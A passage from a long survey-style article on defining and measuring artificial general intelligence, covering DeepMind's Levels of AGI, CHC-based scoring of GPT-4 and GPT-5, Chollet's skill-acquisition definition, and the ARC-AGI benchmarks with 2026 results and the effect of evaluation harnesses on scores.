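Later work on language models still uses the curve. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should measure generality directly instead of trying to measure intelligence. They point out that two models can have the same average score even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest. The 2021 formula was designed to distinguish between an agent that passes every task of difficulty 0 to 5 and one that fails all of those but passes every task of difficulty 5 to 10. But their formula for spread gives both agents the same generality, because it measures how tightly successes cluster around their own average difficulty.

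Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each of 16,108 questions on 18 separate demands instead of a single scale of difficulty. The demands include logical reasoning, knowledge of a field, and working out what another person believes. For each of 15 language models, they plot one curve per demand and condense the curves into a profile of abilities. If a model's ability on one demand is 2 and a question requires 4, the model will probably fail, and the profile shows why. An average score doesn't show why a model fails. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but that figure doesn't show which problems it would miss.

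### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI*, a paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates breadth from level with a grid. The rows are levels of performance. The columns are "narrow", for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples in the grid are as of September 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
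|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
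| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None in 2023 |

Above the Emerging level, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. To be rated at a level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programs, but Morris and colleagues judged them only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore rated the chatbots Emerging overall.

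By design, exceptional performance on a minority of tasks does not raise a system's level. A system that beat every human at four tasks in ten and matched an unskilled person at the rest would be Emerging. A system that reached the 50th percentile on nine tasks in ten but excelled at nothing would be Competent. That seems right for a measure of general ability, although an employer might well prefer the first system.

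The grid also shows how people can agree on the facts about a given model and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they require different levels of performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, a claim Morris and colleagues place at the Emerging level. Legg's idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do fits Competent. OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, fits Exceptional.

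### Why autonomy has its own scale

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, in six steps from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. People still decide which step to use. Even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, people who are learning to drive or who enjoy driving would have reason to switch the system off.

The two scales also don't match exactly. Morris and colleagues expect that people could use either an Expert narrow system or a merely Emerging general one as a consultant. A general system performs unevenly across tasks, and it may be good enough at the one someone asks about.

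*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a proposal by Feng and colleagues that takes the separation further by grading the user's role instead of the machine's. The roles range from an operator who approves everything to an observer who can only read the logs. On this view, autonomy is a design decision, and it would have to be measured by how often the system requests a person's involvement, not by tests of capability.

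### Five grades instead of two

The objection of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the grid treats generality as binary is right about its columns. It is less fair to the definition behind them, since the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard can obviously be larger or smaller. Morris and colleagues simply never divided that range into steps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do, with a zero grade for systems that can perform no task in any domain and five grades above it:

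| Grade | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| 2 | A closely related set of tasks with a common structure | Waymo's driverless car |
| 3 | Tasks in several domains that call on different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 4 | Tasks in most domains of human thought | None given |
| 5 | Every human cognitive task in every domain | None given |

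The two chatbots share a grade even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could use tools such as a web browser, above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, complexity of goals and power to affect the world. Those differences should not affect a grade that measures only breadth.

But the wording of the grades still depends on level. The first two grades require "mastery" or the ability to "master" a task, and the next two require a system to operate "successfully". ChatGPT-3.5 earns grade 3 for success in several domains, while Morris and colleagues put the ChatGPT of 2023 at about the level of an unskilled person on most tasks. Both judgements can be true only if success requires a fairly low level of performance, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never specify that level.

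The grades also depend on what counts as one domain. This scheme treats driving as a single domain. If it counted route planning, reading road signs and predicting what pedestrians will do as separate domains, the same car could arguably get a higher grade.

### Breadth without skill

Both approaches run into trouble if they leave out level altogether. In the 2021 formulas, an agent that passes all of the very easiest tasks and no others has infinite generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept this, and give a generic assistant that can do only a wide range of simple things as a case worth recognising. An agent that fails every task also has infinite generality, which is harder to accept. Its capability and first moment are both zero, so its spread is zero. The rescaled version doesn't solve the problem, because it gives zero divided by zero.

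Morris and colleagues avoid this by refusing to count breadth without performance. They replied to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that a model which can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet general in the way that matters. This is surely right about the stone, but it doesn't settle how well a system must perform, and that may not need settling. One can count the tasks a system performs at the level of an unskilled person, then at the 50th percentile, and so on up. Breadth has a definite meaning at each level, and anyone who dislikes one threshold can use the count at another.

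### Who chooses the tasks

Choosing the tasks is harder than choosing the bar, because tasks have no natural order. The generality of the verbal specialist from the ten-level example changes with the mix of tasks, even though its abilities stay the same. If half the tasks at every level are verbal, its generality is 0.2. If nine in ten are verbal, its capability rises to 9, its spread falls to 3 and its generality rises to 0.33. On a purely verbal test, its generality is infinite.

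Morris and colleagues explicitly leave open which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some should be compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, because people are also inconsistent and are still considered generally intelligent. They do not require physical tasks, want tasks that people value even when those are hard to score, and suggest a "living" benchmark that testers keep adding tasks to. In their view, failing a single ordinary task that people can typically do would be enough to show that a system has not reached a given level. This rule is hard to reconcile with a pass mark below 100%, and their only answer is that the remaining failures will eventually be too obscure to matter in practice.

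A definition based on tasks that people value raises the question of which people. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Attard-Frost's definition of intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance", which is shaped partly by whoever measures it. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions, although the verdict largely depends on these details. Aguilera Briones would also ask who wrote the definition, who certifies that a system meets it, and who may revise it. A company that profits from a particular verdict may still propose a good criterion, but the public has the same reason for caution as with a safety standard written by the firm that must meet it.

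This applies to *Levels of AGI*, which came from a company that builds the systems it grades. Morris and colleagues did say that one reason they didn't propose a benchmark themselves was that it needed perspectives from other organisations and disciplines. Academic authorship doesn't remove the problem either. Zhou and colleagues used 18 demands that were fixed in advance rather than derived from the data. Their team's *ADELE technical blog* describes these as a moderate set of basic capabilities, chosen on the premise that all cognitive tasks share common ground.

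The premise may be correct, but it needs support from outside the test, and researchers usually look for that support in the study of human cognition. Burnell and colleagues took the list of abilities in Google DeepMind's 2026 framework from this research.

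## Definitions drawn from human psychology

For more than a century, psychologists have argued about what intelligence is. The closest they have come to a public agreement is *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement signed by 52 professors and published in the *Wall Street Journal*. It defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning quickly from experience. It describes this capability as a broad ability to make sense of one's surroundings and work out what to do, beyond book learning or skill at taking tests.

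Academics agreed less than the statement's 52 signatures suggest. Linda Gottfredson, the psychologist who drafted it, invited 131 academics to sign. They had less than a week to answer and could not change the text. She failed to reach 31 of them in time, and 48 of the other 100 declined. Of those 48, seven thought the statement did not represent mainstream opinion, 11 said they did not know enough to judge, and 30 had other reasons, such as dislike of publishing in a newspaper or fear of losing funding. Four people rejected the idea of general intelligence itself.

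Politics also affected who signed. Gottfredson wrote the statement during the uproar over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about IQ and American society, and most of its 25 points concern IQ scores, heredity and differences between groups. In one point, she allows that genes may contribute to IQ differences between racial groups, a claim that mainstream researchers now consider discredited. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who refused to sign, counted only ten experts in mental measurement among the signatories. The list is decent evidence of what one research tradition believed, but it did not come from a poll of psychologists.

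The definition is also too loose for testing a machine. It names some abilities but sets no tasks and no required level. It relies on the statement's further claim about people, that very different kinds of intelligence tests all measure the same thing. AI researchers have therefore turned to a more detailed model of human abilities.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model sorts human mental abilities into three levels. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, which people use on new problems, from crystallized ability, the knowledge they have built up, and developed the theory with John Horn. John Carroll surveyed a huge number of studies that used factor analysis, a technique for finding the clusters of closely correlated tests that point to abilities narrower than *g*. Kevin McGrew later merged Carroll's results with Cattell and Horn's theory.

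The merged model has *g* at the top. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), McGrew's version has 16 broad abilities in the middle (such as fluid reasoning, short-term memory and visual processing) and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The narrow abilities include induction, which means finding the rule behind some examples, and spatial scanning, which people use to find their way through a printed maze.

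Most major IQ tests given one-on-one now follow this model fairly closely. The model has critics within psychology, but it rests on about a century of data on how people's scores vary together. Those data can't show how much of each ability a mind needs to count as general.

### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include McGrew, turns the model into a standard for machines. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning both the breadth and the level of its abilities. The definition leaves out touch and movement to measure the mind rather than sensors and muscles. The remaining abilities fall into ten domains worth ten points each, and an AI that earns all 100 points is an AGI.

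| Domain | Examples of what the tests ask for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete; the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document; correcting typing errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip under several constraints; inferring a card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
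| Working memory | Putting nonsense words in alphabetical order; answering questions about a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating shapes in the mind; finding a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech; repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
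| Speed | Copying text; reacting to a signal; moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they set no fixed exam and leave graders to use the best tests available at the time. They advise rewording questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals, and they usually treat a high score on any one dataset as necessary but not sufficient. This makes the standard harder to game, but they accept that two careful graders could give the same model different totals.

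The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100 requires mastery of everything on the list, including calculus, musical judgement and a test of tracking sights and sounds at the same time, so many people with university degrees would presumably fall short.

GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where a model benefits most from a large amount of training text. Its results elsewhere were uneven, with full marks for deduction and none for the card-sorting task. Both models lost all four points available for accurate recall because they often made things up. One test question is about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

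The most striking result is that both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, with no points for linking unrelated items, keeping the gist of events or recalling things word for word. The tests ask an AI to remember the name of someone it met yesterday, the plot of a film from last weekend, or a new balance sheet format a colleague explained earlier in the week. Users often get around this limitation by putting everything relevant into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

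Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models, which would be much more useful now. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still used the 2025 figures. Some of those figures are certainly out of date. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, can work out the goals of unfamiliar games without instructions, usually in fewer moves than a typical person. It would be surprising if such a model still scored zero at inferring a card-sorting rule. But results from separate benchmarks can't be combined into a total score for the ten domains, and they don't show how the model would score on memory.

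### What an average hides

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that an AI with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage would get nine points towards general intelligence from those two domains, even though it could retain nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall while having a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside the total.

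An equally weighted score also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. McGrew counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as one of his 16 broad abilities, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. If they had combined the two and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61% with no change in its abilities.

Another remedy is to change the kind of average. The ordinary arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number, so a strength in one domain fully makes up for a weakness in another. The geometric mean multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. The harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of the scores (1 divided by each) and then takes the reciprocal of the result. Both are pulled towards the low scores, the harmonic mean more strongly. Here are three imaginary systems with scores in three domains:

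| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| 1.0, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All these means belong to one family, which Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses to build a stricter score. For domain scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

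Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The result is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls toward negative infinity. Fourati averages the results over every value of p from −1 to 1. A system whose scores are all equal gets the same result as under the arithmetic mean, and a system with uneven scores gets a lower one.

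Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues now give. The score falls to 50% when p is 0.5, to 16% with the geometric mean, and to roughly zero with the harmonic mean. Averaged over the whole range of p, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

The 24% looks more precise than it is. A zero in any domain makes the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean impossible to calculate, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million. The same method gives about 23% for the 57% profile. But counting GPT-5's memory storage as 1% would raise the result to about 36%, and no memory test is exact enough to tell 1% from one in a million. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results of 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. This is weak support because percentages on different tests have no common unit.

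The measure is more informative about which improvements matter. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage rises from 0 to 30% and nothing else changes. On the 57% profile, the arithmetic mean would rise only to 60%, but the coherence-based score would jump to about 54%. Whether that jump is justified depends on what the system is for. People with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories and still converse and reason well, though they would struggle to hold most jobs. Their loss counts as a tenth of the mind in an average and as nearly the whole mind under a strict bottleneck rule. Neither seems right, which is a good reason to look at the separate scores.

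### A profile in place of a total

In their 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking, including whether it is likely to be wrong. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic ones at once.

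The list draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as on correlations between test scores. It divides the mind quite differently from the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues. Factual knowledge is part of memory, and mathematics is not a separate faculty. Speed isn't a faculty either, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, so evaluators would measure it separately. An AI that learned a great deal in training but nothing afterward would earn credit in fewer categories than under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

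Burnell and colleagues also propose a different human standard, based on a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. These people would take the same tests as the AI, with the same instructions and tools. The tests would be private, so that no model could have trained on them, and an independent group would check the tests and the results. For each faculty, the evaluators would report what percentage of the sample the AI outperformed and how uncertain that figure was.

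An AI below the human median on any of the ten faculties would have a significant weakness, even if it beat everyone at the other nine. An AI above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each. Few people would pass this test. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. People's abilities are positively correlated, so the true share must be higher, but still well below half.

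Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about workarounds. Burnell and colleagues ask how well a system keeps track of information over time, regardless of the mechanism, so an AI that saved notes to a file and reread them the next day could do well on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues think that relying on retrieval from an outside store hides a missing ability. But Burnell and colleagues admit that a history quiz measures searching instead of memory if the AI can search the internet during the quiz.

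The framework included three invented profiles but no scores for real systems, and many of the tests it required did not exist yet. When Burnell and colleagues announced it in March 2026, Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing. The scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues is cruder, but people could use it immediately.

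### Do human factors describe machines?

The CHC model's broad abilities and *g* both come from comparing people with one another, and abilities might divide differently among AI models. Krakauer (2026) looked for such differences in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* by treating 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. Nineteen of the models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in those scores, far more than *g* accounts for in people. Knowledge and mathematics are separate broad abilities in the CHC model, but they were hardly separable among these AI models.

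That factor may reflect little more than when the models were released. Later models are generally better at everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across a sample that mixes early and late models. The correlations may also arise because models learn from overlapping text and companies tune them for well-known benchmarks. When Krakauer split the models by period and used four benchmarks, the main factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. By then some companies were training models to reason at length, and a second factor seemed to separate reasoning from recall. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish that separation.

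None of this establishes the right categories for AI or gives any reason to assume that they are the human ones. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a relation found in one population, including any in the CHC model, needs fresh evidence before anyone applies it to another. Aguilera Briones likewise regards it as an open question whether a test item written for people measures the same property in a machine.

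Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a definition has to start from humans because they are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also test narrow abilities separately, which makes it harder for strength in one to hide the lack of another. Burnell and colleagues concede that parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems, and that AI will probably have abilities with no human counterpart. It can already perceive its surroundings by laser, for example. They call their list a starting point and say that researchers still have to find out how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

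These replies are good enough if the aim is a checklist. A machine that can't remember yesterday's conversation falls short of people in that respect, however its other abilities are organised. (The AI researcher Yann LeCun separately objects to using humans as the standard for generality at all.) But human testing also depends on inferring untested abilities from test results, and the replies don't help with that. A large vocabulary is a good sign that a person learns quickly, because people acquire words one at a time from what they happen to hear and read. GPT-5 got nine points out of ten for general knowledge and none for storing new memories. Its knowledge came from training that had already ended, so it didn't show what the model could still learn.

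## Learning unfamiliar tasks: Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks tests of intelligence should mainly measure what a system can still learn. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes a skill from the process that produced it. A network that plays one video game well has a skill, but any intelligence belongs to the process that turned practice at the game into that network.

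Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far it had to generalise beyond that practice. In simplified form:

Intelligence = the average, over all tasks in the scope, of value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Value | How much the evaluator cares about the task |
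| Skill | The level of performance the system reaches |
| Generalisation difficulty | The share of a good solution that is missing from both the system's starting state and the simplest program that handled its practice |
| Priors | The share of a good solution already present in the system at the start |
| Experience | The relevant new information the system gets from practice, measured against the same solution |

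Chollet measures the last three quantities by program length, using the same Kolmogorov complexity as Legg and Hutter. So nobody can calculate the quantities exactly, and their values again depend on the choice of reference machine.

Suppose two programs learn a card game to the same standard. The first starts with 10% of what it needs, gets 40% from practice and must generalise to supply the remaining 50%. Leaving out value and skill, which are equal for both programs, its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second starts with 60%, gets 30% from practice and generalises to supply only the last 10%, so it scores 0.1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.11. The first therefore counts as nine times as intelligent, even though both play equally well.

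Chollet gives a small example of what generalising involves. A learner is told that the number −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on the next number, −0.1, which is also true. A learner that stored the first two numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Under Chollet's formula, a task contributes nothing if the simplest program that worked in training also works in the test. Many of the very simple environments that dominate Legg and Hutter's measure are probably tasks of this kind.

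### Skill that developers can buy

Developers who know a task in advance can build a system with almost any level of skill at it, either by writing the solution into the program or by training the system on so many examples that hardly anything in the test is new. A high score is then good evidence of skill at that task but not at others.

Chollet's formula discounts both built-in solutions, which count as priors, and extra training, which counts as experience. Either can leave a system less to generalise. The gigantic lookup table that Legg and Hutter were willing to call intelligent would score about zero, because it holds every answer from the start. Chollet's measure depends on how a system acquired its abilities, so it is hard to apply to a commercial language model, because few people outside the company know what went into its training.

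Under Chollet's definition, prior knowledge counts against a system only if it is relevant to the task. A model learning a card game is penalized for having been trained on the game's rules, but hardly at all for having been trained on text about Napoleon. The practical solution is to test systems on tasks where their training data gives them little help.

Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring all possible minds on one scale. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points but bad at finding the longest one, and they can hardly handle puzzles in four dimensions. Chollet concludes that generality is a matter of degree within a chosen scope, and that AI researchers should choose human tasks as that scope.

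The formula does not count computation, time or energy, though Chollet suggests that other researchers could add them. Chollet also does not present it as the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about these ideas, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. This doubt seems right, since an expert who reasons well about familiar problems but is slow to learn new ones would strike most people as intelligent.

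### Coloured grids

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, cell by cell. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives "objects fall down" as a typical rule. In such a puzzle, the first grid has coloured shapes scattered over it, and the second has the same shapes resting at the bottom. People usually see this rule at once, and they take about 30 seconds to solve an average puzzle.

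Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old solutions should not help. The puzzles rely only on what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, purposeful agents, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to be born with. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or facts about the world. Chollet wanted to keep priors and experience roughly equal for everyone, so that differences in score would reflect differences in learning.

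Scores rose slowly until 2024. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. By early 2024, AI companies had scaled up their language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best score was only about 34%. It rose to 53.5% in the 2024 competition, when teams let their models adapt to each puzzle during the test, for instance by training briefly on its examples. Late that year, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, reached 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000.

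Chollet and colleagues take this history as evidence that scaling up the old kind of training was not enough, and the years of slow progress support that view. But o3 needed about a hundred times as much computation to gain its last 12 points, so the amount of computation still mattered after the method changed.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids, but its rules are harder to combine. In one puzzle, the test-taker has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize some coloured objects and fit them into holes of matching shape. In others, each step depends on the result of the previous one. Chollet and colleagues tried candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept those that at least two of them could solve. In May 2025, o3 on its medium setting solved 53% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 3% of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the foundation that runs the tests, lists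 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player does, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In the game cd82, the player has to discover that one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy the picture shown in the top left corner.

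Each game has several levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, lists four abilities the games require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning. The static puzzles had mainly tested the second. The developers published 25 games as a demonstration and kept another 110 private. The private games' rules overlap little with those of the public games.

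To find out how people learn the games, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco and recorded 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants got at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game and no practice. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the about ten people who tried it completed every level.

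This is the basis for ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is easy to misread. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for each public game. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. Across the public games, which are easier than the others, players finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

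The score depends on how many actions a player takes, which is ARC Prize's stand-in for experience. For each level:

Level score = (actions by a typical successful person ÷ actions by the AI)²

If people need 10 actions to finish a level and an AI needs 20, the AI scores 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Because the ratio of human to AI actions is squared, blind trial and error scores almost nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. An AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it also finishes the fourth level with twice as many actions as people need, it gains a quarter of 4/15, which brings its score to about 47%.

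The human baseline was originally the second-best player's result on each level. ARC Prize changed it to the median because one lucky run could set an unfair standard, and the change added about half a point to typical scores. The median includes only people who finished the level, so an AI that scores 100% matches typical successful players on every level of every game, which an ordinary person would not do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

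This system counts only actions that affect the game, so an AI can reason for an hour before pressing a key without lowering its score. The score also leaves out everything a player learned before the first move, whether from playing video games as a child or from a training run. It therefore measures only one part of the denominator in Chollet's formula, and relies on the games being unfamiliar to keep the rest small.

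### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The main results for 2026, shown below, come from 55 private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. In the standard harness, the model sees the game and carries forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's memory features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

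| Model | Month | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Harness not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | | | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% | |

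The table includes the last column because ARC Prize lists results from both harnesses together without labels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports separate figures for the two harnesses for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the standard harness score for Claude Fable 5.2. The unlabelled 97.7% for Fable probably comes from the Provider Adapter, since the standard harness gave 81.2%.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score, which many people compared with GPT-5.6's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from two different tests, and admits that the publication's own earlier coverage made the same comparison. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge gain for two months.

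A model could score well on the static puzzles and still score poorly on the games. According to ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small, a November model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

### What went wrong in the spring

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the two models failed at a time when the best scores were still below 1%. ARC Prize staff used AI tools to review 160 recorded games and checked the findings by hand. In the most common failure, a model detected what a key did but never worked out how to use that effect to complete the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had detected by its fourth move that the container turned and by its sixth that the paint poured, but it did not connect either effect with the picture it had to copy.

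Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. Sometimes a model won a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. The error did not matter until the next level.

According to ARC Prize, Opus settled on wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 could hardly settle on any. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing. The harness may have caused part of what looked like a limit on the model's ability to learn.

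### The same network with a better memory

When OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July, it found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had a record of its moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning between moves and the software summarised the record when it grew too long, instead of cutting it off. OpenAI calls this summarising "compaction". On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better score, and the public games are the easier set. But the network was the same in both runs, which is unusual for comparisons on this subject, so the whole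 improvement came from architecture, if that term includes the memory around the network.

Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. There was also some dispute over whether the official test had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's already had. If it did, the July scores of GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 are not quite comparable, even though both are official.

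In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run, rounded here to the nearest $1,000:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
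|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
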